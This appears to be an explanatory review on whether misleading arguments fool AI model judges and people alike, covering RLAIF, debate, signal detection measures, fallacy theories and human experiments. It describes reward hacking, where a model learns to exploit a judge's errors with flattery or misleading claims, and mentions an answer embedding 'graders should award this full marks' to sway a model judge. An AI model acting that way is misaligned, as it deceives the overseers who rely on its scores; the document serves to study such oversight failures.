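# Which misleading arguments fool AI judges, and do the same ones fool people?

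## Judges, argument forms and what counts as being fooled

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check much of what other language models write. A model judge is a language model that grades an answer or picks the winner between answers or debaters. The answers often come with explanations, worked steps or speeches in their favour, and a bad argument can lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. Bad arguments fool people too, and philosophers have catalogued the ones that work since Aristotle. How far the two sets of weaknesses overlap matters because developers train AI systems on model judges' verdicts, while people remain responsible for what those systems do.

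### What model judges do, and who stands behind them

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for AI judging. The judge may score a single response, for example from 1 to 10. It may compare two responses and choose the better one. Or it may grade a response against a reference answer, which helps with factual questions that the judge could not reliably answer alone. Organizations also have one model audit another's work before they act on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance checks among the uses.

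Misleading a judge matters more when its verdicts are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between candidate responses, and a preference model (many papers say "reward model") learns from those choices to predict which response people would prefer. The language model is then trained to raise that predicted score. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human choices with a model judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their judge eight times on each answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes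 a pairwise version in which an output's reward is its average win rate against the other outputs for the same prompt. This took roughly six times as long as scoring outputs one by one.

Human judgments still matter partly because a model judge usually stands in for a person. A key objective of using model judges is to approximate human preferences, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues that strong model judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time but systematically favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output.

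The other reason is that when a bad argument fools a model judge, a human overseer has a chance to catch the error only if the argument doesn't fool them too. A human overseer is a person whose verdict on an AI system's output helps to evaluate, train or approve the system.

Human verdicts can be wrong too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human evaluators contradict themselves on complex tasks when given the same consistency tests as models. An experiment on misleading arguments therefore needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows independently of human verdicts, and it should measure agreement with people separately.

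Reward hacking means raising the score a judge gives without doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues describe how a model in training learns to produce whatever a judge's systematic errors reward, such as flattery, bragging or misleading claims. They expect the same to happen when a human supervisor cannot accurately evaluate a more capable system's work. A judge's weakness for a certain kind of argument is one such error, and a model can learn to exploit it in training without anyone intending to deceive.

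### Argument forms, fallacies and rhetorical devices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as premises that offer support to a conclusion. The premises may guarantee the conclusion, as in a mathematical proof, or only make it more likely. An argument form is the pattern of that support, apart from the topic. "A cardiologist says this drug is safe, so it is safe" and "a structural engineer says this bridge is safe, so it is safe" share one form, the appeal to authority.

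A fallacy is a form of argument that people commonly think supports its conclusion less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the working definition "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". One of its examples is the argument that dropping a gasoline tax lowered unemployment, because the government dropped the tax in the second quarter and unemployment fell in the fourth. This infers cause from sequence, but new machinery or foreign demand might have caused the fall.

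The appeal to authority is also on the standard lists of fallacies, but it is sometimes reasonable. It makes sense to trust a cardiologist about a heart drug, though not an actor. The philosopher Douglas Walton's approach, which *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) examines, treats such forms as presumptive, meaning that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion but should first ask the critical questions that go with the form. For authority, these would include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. A judge that gives some weight to a real expert has made no mistake, so an experiment that scores every such case as gullibility will overstate how often judges are fooled.

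Rhetorical devices, by contrast, are features of presentation, such as length, jargon, flattery or emphasis, that can persuade without adding evidence. For example, rewriting "the change fixes the bug" as "the remediation resolves the underlying defect condition" makes the same claim with no new support, yet some readers will trust the second version more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) call this tendency pro-jargon bias in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In practice, devices can be hard to separate from content. When Liu and colleagues lengthened speeches to test for a preference for length, the longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so a reader who preferred them might have been responding to the reason.

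### Debate and consultancy

Some questions have answers that are too hard for a judge, human or AI, to check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes one proposed remedy, in which two AI systems debate before a judge. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, the judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

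Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each side has a motive to bring up whatever damages the other. This depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. A misleading form of argument that judges find more convincing than its refutation would be a counterexample.

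In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, right or wrong, without an opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assigned their consultant the true and the false statement in separate runs and let the judge ask questions. Elasky and colleagues instead had the system defend an answer it had produced itself. They argued that forcing a model to defend a claim it would reject makes consultancy look worse than it is. Most experiments with planted arguments resemble consultancy more than debate, because nobody objects to the argument.

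### Three questions that need separate answers

One can ask which argument forms and devices sway model judges, which sway people, and whether optimizing arguments against a model judge turns up arguments that also sway people. Quite different kinds of experiments bear on each question.

Findings about AI judges may not hold for people. Carro and colleagues showed human and AI judges debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models had no comparable gain in most settings, and in some their accuracy fell.

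The question about optimization is harder to settle, and evidence that models and people have similar weaknesses on average would not settle it. The simplest form of optimization is best-of-N, which generates N candidate texts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose a system writes 1,000 jargon-laden arguments for wrong answers, and the model judge and human readers each fall for 100. By the usual measure, the two are equally vulnerable to jargon. But if the system keeps only the 100 arguments that fooled the model, the number that also mislead people could be 100 if people fell for the same ones, about 10 if the two sets are unrelated, or 0 if the sets do not overlap.

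The same arguments will fool both AI judges and people only if they transfer, meaning that an argument chosen because it sways one judge also sways another. Heavy selection may make transfer less likely, because a search through very many candidates picks out texts with unusually high scores, and some of those scores will be due to quirks of that particular judge. Heavy selection could also make transfer more likely, if the search finds a rare argument that sways almost any reader. Finding out which happens requires showing the selected arguments to people.

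### Persuaded and fooled

An argument persuades a judge if it makes the judge more likely to accept a conclusion, and fools the judge if it changes a right verdict to a wrong one. The same confident explanation might lead a judge to accept a wrong answer it had correctly rejected, or a right answer it had mistakenly rejected. If an experimenter tests the explanation only on wrong answers, a rise in acceptance could mean either that the judge has lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or that it has become more lenient with all answers.

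Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which separates two quantities. Discriminability is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever its standard of proof. The decision criterion is how much apparent support the judge demands before accepting an answer. For example, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) cites jury research finding that instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty from innocent defendants.

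Percentage correct mixes how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart with how readily they give one of the answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people trying to recognize faces they saw earlier. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other says "old" more readily, and is right about 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet on the standard assumptions their memories are equally good and they differ only in how willing they are to say "old".

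For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, two rates are enough for the calculation. Let CRR (correct rejection rate) be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and IRR (incorrect rejection rate) the share of right answers that it rejects. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 1 − CRR. Let z be the normal quantile, the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers. Discriminability d' and criterion c are then

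$$d' = z(\mathrm{CRR}) - z(\mathrm{IRR})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\mathrm{CRR}) + z(\mathrm{IRR})\,]$$

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for judges of questions about images. A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell right from wrong at all. A lower c means a more lenient judge.

In an invented example, a judge that sees no arguments rejects 42% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. The z values are about −0.20 and −0.74, which gives a d' of 0.54 and a c of −0.47. When every answer comes with a fluent explanation, the judge rejects 30% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones. The z values are then about −0.52 and −1.13, so d' is 0.60 and c is −0.83. The last column of the table shows a different outcome, in which the explanations make the judge accept more wrong answers but not more right ones.

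| | No argument | Argument helps all answers | Argument helps wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| Right answers rejected (IRR) | 23% | 13% | 23% |
| Discriminability d' | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Criterion c | −0.47 | −0.83 | −0.63 |
| Accuracy on an even mix | 59.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The judge in the middle column accepts 12 more of 100 wrong answers than before, so the explanations have fooled it at least 12 times. It also accepts 10 more of 100 right answers, so its accuracy drops by only one point, and someone looking at accuracy alone would miss almost all of the explanations' effect. The judge's d' has if anything gone up slightly, so it is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it would look much worse from the wrong answers alone.

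A stricter standard of acceptance might fix the problem in the middle column, but not the one in the last column. The judge there has become less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a stricter standard would make it reject both.

A shift in the criterion can still do harm when the verdicts serve as rewards. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. In their experiments, consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the model pairings where debate helped, adding a critic cut the rate of wrongly accepted answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongly rejected answers roughly unchanged.

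Nor does more argument always make a judge more lenient. Chen and colleagues showed five model judges recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked them. The judges went on catching nearly all the planted errors, but the most susceptible one went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. (Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the "yes" response, so in their paper a more negative c means a stricter judge, the reverse of the convention above.)

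A judge who has to choose between two debaters cannot accept both, so the choice does not show whether the judge is lenient in general. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the rhetorical treatment sometimes to the side with the true answer and sometimes to the other. Their human judges generally moved towards the treated side whether or not its answer was true, so the treatment fooled them only when that side was wrong.

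Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is independent of the criterion only if the apparent support for right answers and for wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, which a plain accept-or-reject experiment cannot test. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. When c has moved a long way, a small change in d', such as the one from 0.54 to 0.60, may therefore be an artefact of that assumption. The two rejection rates do not depend on either assumption. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that anyone who deploys a model judge report its false acceptances and false rejections separately, measured against known answers.

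## Theory: why weak arguments persuade, and why models might share human weaknesses

An experimenter can measure how often arguments fool a judge by counting false acceptances and false rejections, but these counts don't explain why. Three kinds of theory have guided much of the research on why weak arguments persuade people. Bayesian theory treats an argument as evidence, pragma-dialectics treats it as a move in a discussion, and dual-process theories focus on how much effort the listener puts into judging it. All three are about people, so applying them to AI judges requires further argument.

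### Arguments as evidence

"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook argument from ignorance, which offers a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. "This drug is safe, because clinical trials found no side effects" has the same form but is reasonable, so the form can't be what makes the ghost argument bad. Philosophers used to explain the weakness of arguments from ignorance by noting that the conclusion doesn't follow logically from the premise. Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that this is true of most everyday arguments, including ones that people are right to act on.

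Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, treat the classical fallacies as forms that can be strong or weak depending on their content. They measure strength with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

$$\frac{P(C\mid e)}{P(\neg C\mid e)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(e\mid C)}{P(e\mid \neg C)}$$

Here C is the claim, ¬C is its negation and e is the argument's evidence. The left side is the odds on the claim after hearing the argument (the posterior odds), and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand (the prior odds). The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 gives the claim no support.

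Suppose someone thinks a drug is as likely to be safe as harmful, so the prior odds are 1. A thorough trial has a 0.95 probability of finding no side effects if the drug is safe and 0.2 if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, and belief that the drug is safe rises from 0.5 to 4.75/5.75, or 0.83. A careless trial might have the same 0.95 probability of finding nothing if the drug is safe, but 0.8 if it is harmful. The ratio is then only about 1.19, and belief rises to 0.54. If nobody ran a trial, "no side effects were found" is true whether the drug is safe or harmful, and belief should stay at 0.5.

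| | Thorough trial | Careless trial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clean result if the drug is safe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of a clean result if the drug is harmful | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Belief that the drug is safe after a clean result | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Belief that the drug is harmful after side effects appear | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that finding side effects is stronger evidence of harm than a clean result is of safety. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue that this holds for many clinical and psychological tests, which is why arguments from ignorance tend to be weaker than arguments from a positive finding. The ghost argument is extremely weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts and most people already doubt that they exist.

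The same calculation can be used to separate good from bad arguments of other forms. An official with power but no expertise may be equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false, so the assertion has a likelihood ratio near 1, while a relevant expert's opinion can have a high one. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, but on this account it is as poor as an argument can be because it changes nobody's belief.

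Slippery slope arguments, which oppose a first step because it may lead to something worse, also depend on how bad the outcome would be. Schaden (2017), in *Rational Interaction and the Pragmatics of the Slippery Slope*, multiplies the value of the feared outcome by the probability of sliding into it, then adds the value of the first step. If the total is negative, a rational person should reject the first step. In an example Schaden takes from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, a town considers security cameras. Some voters would like cameras but not facial recognition, and others object only to the cost. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the second group may support adding facial recognition, which is cheap by comparison. A voter who values plain cameras at +10 and facial recognition at −100 should oppose the cameras if the chance that they lead to facial recognition is above 10%. *Toward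 an Experimental Account of Argumentation* (2014) reviews work suggesting that people find such a slide more believable when the first step resembles the last.

Hahn and Oaksford also distinguish how convinced a listener ends up from how much the argument changed their belief. Someone who is already 90% sure the drug is safe will be 91% sure after the careless trial, while someone who starts at 10% will reach only 35% after the thorough one. An experimenter who recorded only final beliefs could conclude that the careless trial was the better argument.

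One objection is that people rarely have exact probabilities for everyday claims. Hahn and Oaksford reply that a few coarse steps, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", are often enough. A bigger limitation is that Bayes' rule describes how beliefs should change, so it predicts how they do change only if people roughly follow it. If they do, how persuasive a fallacious argument is depends much more on its content than on which fallacy it commits. People are then fooled when they misjudge the probabilities, for example by not considering how a trial of a harmful drug could still produce a clean result, and the remedy is to tell them how careless the trial was.

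### Arguments as moves in a discussion

Pragma-dialectics treats arguing as a way for two parties to resolve a disagreement on its merits. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) sets out ten rules for doing this. Among other things, the parties must let each other speak, defend their positions when asked, attack only positions that the other side actually holds, and not pretend that a disputed premise is common ground. A fallacy is any move that breaks one of the rules.

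This splits up some of the traditional categories. For example, three moves traditionally classed as appeals to authority count as different faults. A speaker who says "take my word for it" and refuses to elaborate has broken the obligation to defend a position. One who answers a challenge by listing personal achievements has offered something irrelevant. One who cites an expert from the wrong field has argued from expertise, which is allowed, but has done it badly.

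In studies, people mostly judged blatant violations of the rules unreasonable, which leaves unexplained why fallacies succeed in ordinary life. Van Eemeren and Garssen suggest that they succeed because they are disguised as reasonable moves. Listeners tend to presume that anyone who gives reasons is being reasonable, and the sound and unsound versions of a move can look alike. "I'd think about your career before publishing that" could be a threat or friendly advice. "We shouldn't regard the factory as the source of the pollution, because closing it would ruin the town" could be a proposal about what to do or a statement about where the pollution comes from, and the consequences matter only to the proposal. Whether a move is reasonable also depends on the setting. Questioning a witness's reliability is appropriate in a criminal trial but may be out of place in an academic debate.

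On this account, a violation should mostly fail when it is open and do better when it resembles a legitimate move. Van Eemeren and Garssen suggest that a speaker could also hide a fallacy by making it hard for the other side to ask critical questions. In an experiment that shows a judge a single argument, there is no opponent to ask them. In a debate, however, the judge can check the transcript to see whether a debater attacked a position that nobody took.

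In pragma-dialectics, the ghost argument is a fallacy because it unfairly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn objects that shifting the burden is unfair only because the argument is already poor. The argument seems weak even on a page, where there is no discussion and no burden to shift, while the drug argument, which has the same form, seems fine. Hahn's objection seems right about arguments from ignorance, but less so about threats. Bayes' rule can explain why a threat doesn't support the speaker's claim, but not the further harm it does by stopping the other side from answering. Hahn and Oaksford themselves accept that rules of discussion are needed because the best argument may never come up if one side silences the other.

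### Cues and effort

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) presents a dual-process theory in which elaboration means careful thought about the information that bears on an issue. People who are motivated and able to elaborate are persuaded mainly by the quality of the arguments, which the paper calls the central route. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely more on peripheral cues, such as an attractive speaker or a long list of reasons, that let them form an opinion without examining the arguments.

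Petty and Cacioppo compare this to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each question to what they know. The other hasn't, and falls back on rules such as "'a' is seldom the correct answer". The second student might be trying very hard, but effort isn't enough without knowledge of the subject. Human overseers may face the same problem when an AI system's work is beyond their expertise.

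The heuristic-systematic model of Shelly Chaiken and colleagues gives a fuller account of when people stop thinking. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) describe people as preferring the least effortful way of judging that gives them as much confidence as they want, a level called the "sufficiency threshold". If a simple rule such as "experts are usually right" gives enough confidence, the person need not think further. More important decisions raise the threshold and call for more careful thought. In an early test, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found that people who expected to discuss a topic later responded to the number of arguments and not to how likable the communicator was.

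The two models differ on whether cues and careful thought compete. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues lose influence as people examine the arguments more closely. In Chaiken's, both can operate at once, as *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) explains. For example, an expert's name can add to the effect of a good argument or make the argument itself seem better.

Both models predict that jargon, length and confident delivery will persuade most when the audience is distracted, uninterested or lacks the knowledge to judge the argument. Petty and Cacioppo add that opinions formed this way should be less stable and easier to reverse with counterarguments. Careful thought does not always protect people, because someone with a stake in the answer may think hard only to defend the answer they prefer.

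In practice, cues are hard to separate from evidence because the same feature can be a cue for one reader and evidence for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer a brand. Some smokers might weigh the reasons, while teenage non-smokers might only notice how many there are. The longer speeches in Liu and colleagues' debates have the same ambiguity.

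Dual-process theories also need an outside standard for what counts as a good argument. Hahn notes that persuasion researchers have often established argument quality by asking a separate group of participants which arguments seem strong. Because these ratings show which arguments people find convincing rather than which ones should convince them, researchers can use them to detect when readers pay attention to the arguments, but not when the arguments fool them.

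### Where the theories conflict

The easiest way to tell the theories apart is to change one thing about an argument or its audience. The table gives each theory's most natural prediction for each change. A cell is empty where the theory makes no definite prediction without further assumptions.

| Change | Bayesian | Pragma-dialectical | Dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader learns that the drug trial was careless | The argument persuades less | – | It persuades less if the reader is thinking about the content |
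| The speaker rewords a threat as advice | The claim gains no support | The move seems more reasonable | – |
| The reader has to decide in a hurry | – | – | Cues matter more and argument quality less |

The dual-process and Bayesian accounts conflict more directly over expert opinion. Dual-process researchers usually class a speaker's expertise as a cue, something a careful reader relies on less. On the Bayesian account, expertise is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. Kruglanski and Thompson also treat it as evidence. They imagine an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, who says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and that freon does destroy it. Another reasons that experts are right, and that Dr. Smith is an expert. Both apply a general rule to a particular fact, and Kruglanski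 and Thompson see no difference in kind between them.

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the influence of evidence depends on how long, complex or noticeable it is. Researchers could test this by giving distracted readers a complicated account of an author's credentials and a one-line argument. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the one-line argument should have more influence because it is easier to take in. The credentials should have more influence if distracted readers rely on cues however complex they are.

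The theories also suggest different remedies. More time or a stronger incentive should help a judge who accepts bad arguments through lack of effort, but may not help one who accepts them because of a wrong belief about the evidence. A judge who thinks the careless drug trial was thorough can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still arrive at 0.83 when the right figure is 0.54. So asking a model judge to reason for longer might correct only the errors caused by lack of effort.

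### Reasons to expect shared weaknesses

Language models are trained to predict human writing, which contains many examples of people accepting bad arguments, so they might learn to accept them too. However, human writing also includes textbooks on fallacies and many examples of people criticizing each other's arguments. A model could learn both responses and use whichever fits the request. It might then identify a false dilemma when asked to look for fallacies, but still be persuaded by one when asked to grade an answer.

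Training on human preferences is a second way models could acquire human weaknesses. If people prefer confident answers, a preference model fitted to their choices will learn to give those answers higher scores.

The third reason would apply even to a model that had learned nothing from people's mistakes. Detail, technical vocabulary and expert agreement usually go along with being right, so any judge that learns from experience will probably come to use them as cues. Hahn's example is that shoe size predicts children's reading ability because both increase with age. The prediction is sound as long as nobody manipulates shoe size, but buying a child bigger shoes won't help them read.

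A system that optimizes its answers for approval interferes in this way. Suppose that 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones ordinarily come with a detailed explanation. An explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so seeing one should raise a judge's belief that the answer is right from 0.5 to 0.62. If an AI system learns to attach a detailed explanation to every answer, the ratio falls to 1 and the explanation no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A human or model judge that still treats it as evidence will be too confident in both.

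A judge who knows about the optimization could correct for it. Schaden assumes that audiences interpret an argument partly by considering what else the speaker could have said, so a poor argument from someone with every reason to use a good one suggests that there are no good ones. By the same reasoning, if a system picks the best of 1,000 arguments for an answer and that argument is only fairly convincing, the judge should probably count this against the answer.

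The argument from useful cues doesn't depend on how a model was trained, but it doesn't imply that the same texts will fool everyone. If each judge's score combines a shared sense of plausibility with the judge's own quirks, larger quirks mean less overlap in which texts fool different judges.

### Reasons to expect different ones

Much of what dual-process theories use to explain human error has no obvious counterpart in a model. A model judge doesn't get bored after hundreds of answers or lose face by changing its verdict. This difference should matter most for arguments that work through social pressure. In guilt by association, a speaker attacks a view by pointing out that some villain held it. Schaden analyses this as partly an attempt to shame people into dropping the view. A model has no reputation to protect, but it might still reject the view because people in its training text react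 to such comparisons that way. A model can also process an argument superficially without being tired, for instance if it has to give a verdict immediately, without working through the problem.

People may also have defences that models lack. *Toward an Experimental Account of Argumentation* describes a proposal by Dan Sperber and colleagues that humans guard against being misinformed by others through "epistemic vigilance", a set of cognitive mechanisms that check whether a source is trustworthy and whether a message is consistent. Training a model to predict text or please raters may not produce the same checks.

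Other weaknesses may come from how models receive information. A model judge receives both its instructions and the answer it is grading as text. An answer containing the sentence "graders should award this full marks" might therefore affect the model as an instruction would, while most human readers would find it suspicious. The theories above were not designed to explain this. It is less clear that models differ from people in their sensitivity to layout and order. Model judges can favour an answer because of its position, as Petty and Cacioppo's unprepared student does.

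Finally, people and models know different things. A model trained on a lot of pharmacology may recognize that a drug trial was too small when a layperson wouldn't. But the layperson may know that their office never uses the accounting procedure a report describes, which the model can't check. Both might be equally prone to arguments from ignorance on average, yet accept bad ones about different subjects. This is quite likely if the Bayesian theory is right, because it attributes the error to the judge's beliefs about particular evidence rather than to the form of the argument.

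### What would settle it

A fair test would show people and models the same arguments, for both right and wrong answers, and compare their verdicts with those of judges who saw no argument. If models share human weaknesses, the arguments that most increase how often models accept wrong answers should also have the largest effect on people. The test should control for question difficulty, since both people and models are easier to mislead on hard questions. It should also check whether they make the same errors within each type of argument, because their average error rates could be similar even if their errors differ.

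How closely we should expect a model to agree with people depends on how closely people agree with each other. Suppose the arguments' effects on one group of readers correlate at only 0.5 with their effects on another. A correlation of 0.45 between the model and either group would then be good evidence of shared weaknesses. A correlation of 0.05 would suggest separate weaknesses, provided the experiment had enough readers and arguments to measure it precisely.

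Researchers can test whether similar errors have similar causes by changing the conditions. If people and models both rely on detailed explanations because right answers usually come with them, both should rely on them less after learning that every answer has one. If more time helps only the people, or reformatting the text helps only the model, the causes are probably different. Testing a model before and after preference training would show whether that training introduced the weakness.

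To settle whether optimized arguments exploit weaknesses that people share, researchers need to compare arguments selected because they sway a model with unselected arguments for the same wrong answers. If the selected arguments make both the model and people accept wrong answers more often, by similar amounts, the model shares those weaknesses with people. If they have a large effect on the model and none on people, in a study with enough readers to detect one, the weaknesses are specific to the model.

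## Experiments on people: which fallacies and devices persuade

Experiments on how people respond to bad arguments mostly measure how reasonable people find an argument, whether they can identify its flaw, or whether it changes what they believe or choose. These measures can give different results. For example, a voter may think it unfair of a candidate to bring up a rival's divorce but still trust the rival less afterwards, and a reader may miss the flaw in an argument for ghosts but still not believe in them.

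It is harder to measure whether an argument fools people, meaning that it moves them from a right verdict to a wrong one. Many of the experiments use questions without a known answer, such as which of two charities deserves a donation, so they can show that an argument changed people's judgments but not that it made them less accurate.

### Personal attacks

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who holds a view instead of the view. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), from a University of Amsterdam project in which van Eemeren took part, tested whether ordinary people object to such attacks. Ninety-two secondary-school pupils read 48 two-line dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Thirty-six of the replies were personal attacks of the three kinds in the table, and twelve were sound criticisms.

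| Reply | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack: the opponent is ignorant, stupid or unreliable | "you don't know the first thing about cars" | 2.91 |
| Indirect attack: the opponent has a selfish motive | "I bet you have set your eye on my camera" | 3.90 |
| Tu quoque ("you too"): the opponent does the same thing | "Your own tummy is getting bigger and bigger" | 4.45 |
| Sound criticism | "you've borrowed my car twice and each time you've damaged it" | 5.29 |

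The pupils rated direct attacks as unreasonable in every setting. They rated the other two kinds as unreasonable only in scientific discussions, and accepted them in political discussions and conversations at home.

Participants were not obviously wrong to accept ad hominem arguments. In one of the scientific dialogues, a speaker doubts that smoking causes cancer because some studies deny it, and the other replies that the tobacco industry sponsors the first speaker's research. The experiment counts this reply as a fallacy because it tries to disqualify the speaker. But on the Bayesian account, someone the industry funds might cite those studies whether or not smoking causes cancer, so a listener who learns about the funding should have less confidence in what the speaker says. A high reasonableness rating for an ad hominem argument is therefore weak evidence of gullibility.

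The low ratings are also hard to interpret because many of the attacks came with phrases such as "are you out of your mind?", so the pupils may have been objecting partly to rudeness. *Insinuated vs Asserted Ad Hominem* (de Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald, 2024) reduced this problem by having the second speaker always begin with "I think you are wrong" and varying only the reason that followed: an open attack, the same attack as an insinuation, or an argument about the topic. In a conversation about cars, an open attack might be "you have always been influenced by advertisements", and the insinuated version "some people really seem to be influenced by advertisements".

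Fifty English speakers rated the second speaker's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 10. Averaged over the three qualities, speakers who argued about the topic scored 5.9, those who hinted at an attack 3.5 and those who attacked openly 3.0. Hinting therefore closed only about half a point of the nearly three-point gap between open attackers and speakers who argued about the topic. Part of that gap probably arose because the speakers who argued about the topic also showed that they knew something about it.

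The extra trust did not reliably make the insinuation more persuasive. In three earlier experiments, De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald asked about persuasion in different ways. Participants saw no difference in how well the two kinds of attack supported the speaker's disagreement, and the kind of attack did not affect which speaker they agreed with. When asked directly, they rated insinuations as more persuasive, but they may have been judging whether the reply was adequate.

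*Are Insinuated Ad Hominem Arguments Rhetorically Effective?* (2025) followed this up with four experiments that varied separately whether the attack was open and whether it was fallacious. An attack on someone's expertise, for instance, can be fair if they are relying on it. Insinuation again made speakers seem more trustworthy, but it didn't consistently make them more persuasive and sometimes seemed to weaken their case. Participants preferred valid arguments to fallacious ones whether the attack was open or not. Hinting therefore mostly reduces the damage to the speaker's reputation, which could still matter if the listener has to rely on the same speaker again.

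### Straw men

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack than the real one. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) used the same dialogues to test straw men on all but one of the measures that matter here. In each dialogue, two speakers discuss which of two charities should get a donation. For example, one charity might have low overheads, while the other spends more on administration but achieves more per dollar. The first speaker gives two arguments for one charity. The second speaker restates those arguments accurately, misrepresents them, or doesn't restate them. In all three versions, the second speaker then gives the same argument for the other charity.

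Three groups of 200 people read the dialogues. One group rated how trustworthy the second speaker was, another rated how reasonable the reply was, and the third said how far they agreed and which charity they would give $1,000 to. The table shows how much the straw man raised or lowered each rating on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Compared with an accurate restatement | Compared with no restatement |
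|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the speaker | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Reasonableness of the reply | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Agreement with the speaker | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Choice of the speaker's charity | 0.00 | +0.11 |

Only the differences in trustworthiness and reasonableness are statistically significant. They are about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The effects on agreement and choice could be zero, but the experiment could also have missed effects of up to about 0.4 points.

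The straw man made the speaker look worse to the groups who rated trustworthiness and reasonableness, but it had no clear effect on which charity the third group chose. No one both rated the speaker and chose a charity, so we can't tell whether the readers who disapproved most would have chosen differently. Younis suggests that readers judged the speaker's fairness to the opponent separately from the quality of the speaker's own argument. This seems sensible, since misquoting someone doesn't weaken the speaker's own argument for a charity.

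It also means the experiment is a mild test of how much harm a straw man can do. Every participant had just read the first speaker's actual words, and the distortions were easy to see. In Younis's pretest, 81 other people rated the straw men 2.5 out of 7 for accuracy and the fair restatements 4.9. A reader who sees only the straw man can't compare it with the original words, which might happen when someone asks a language model to summarize the case against its own recommendation.

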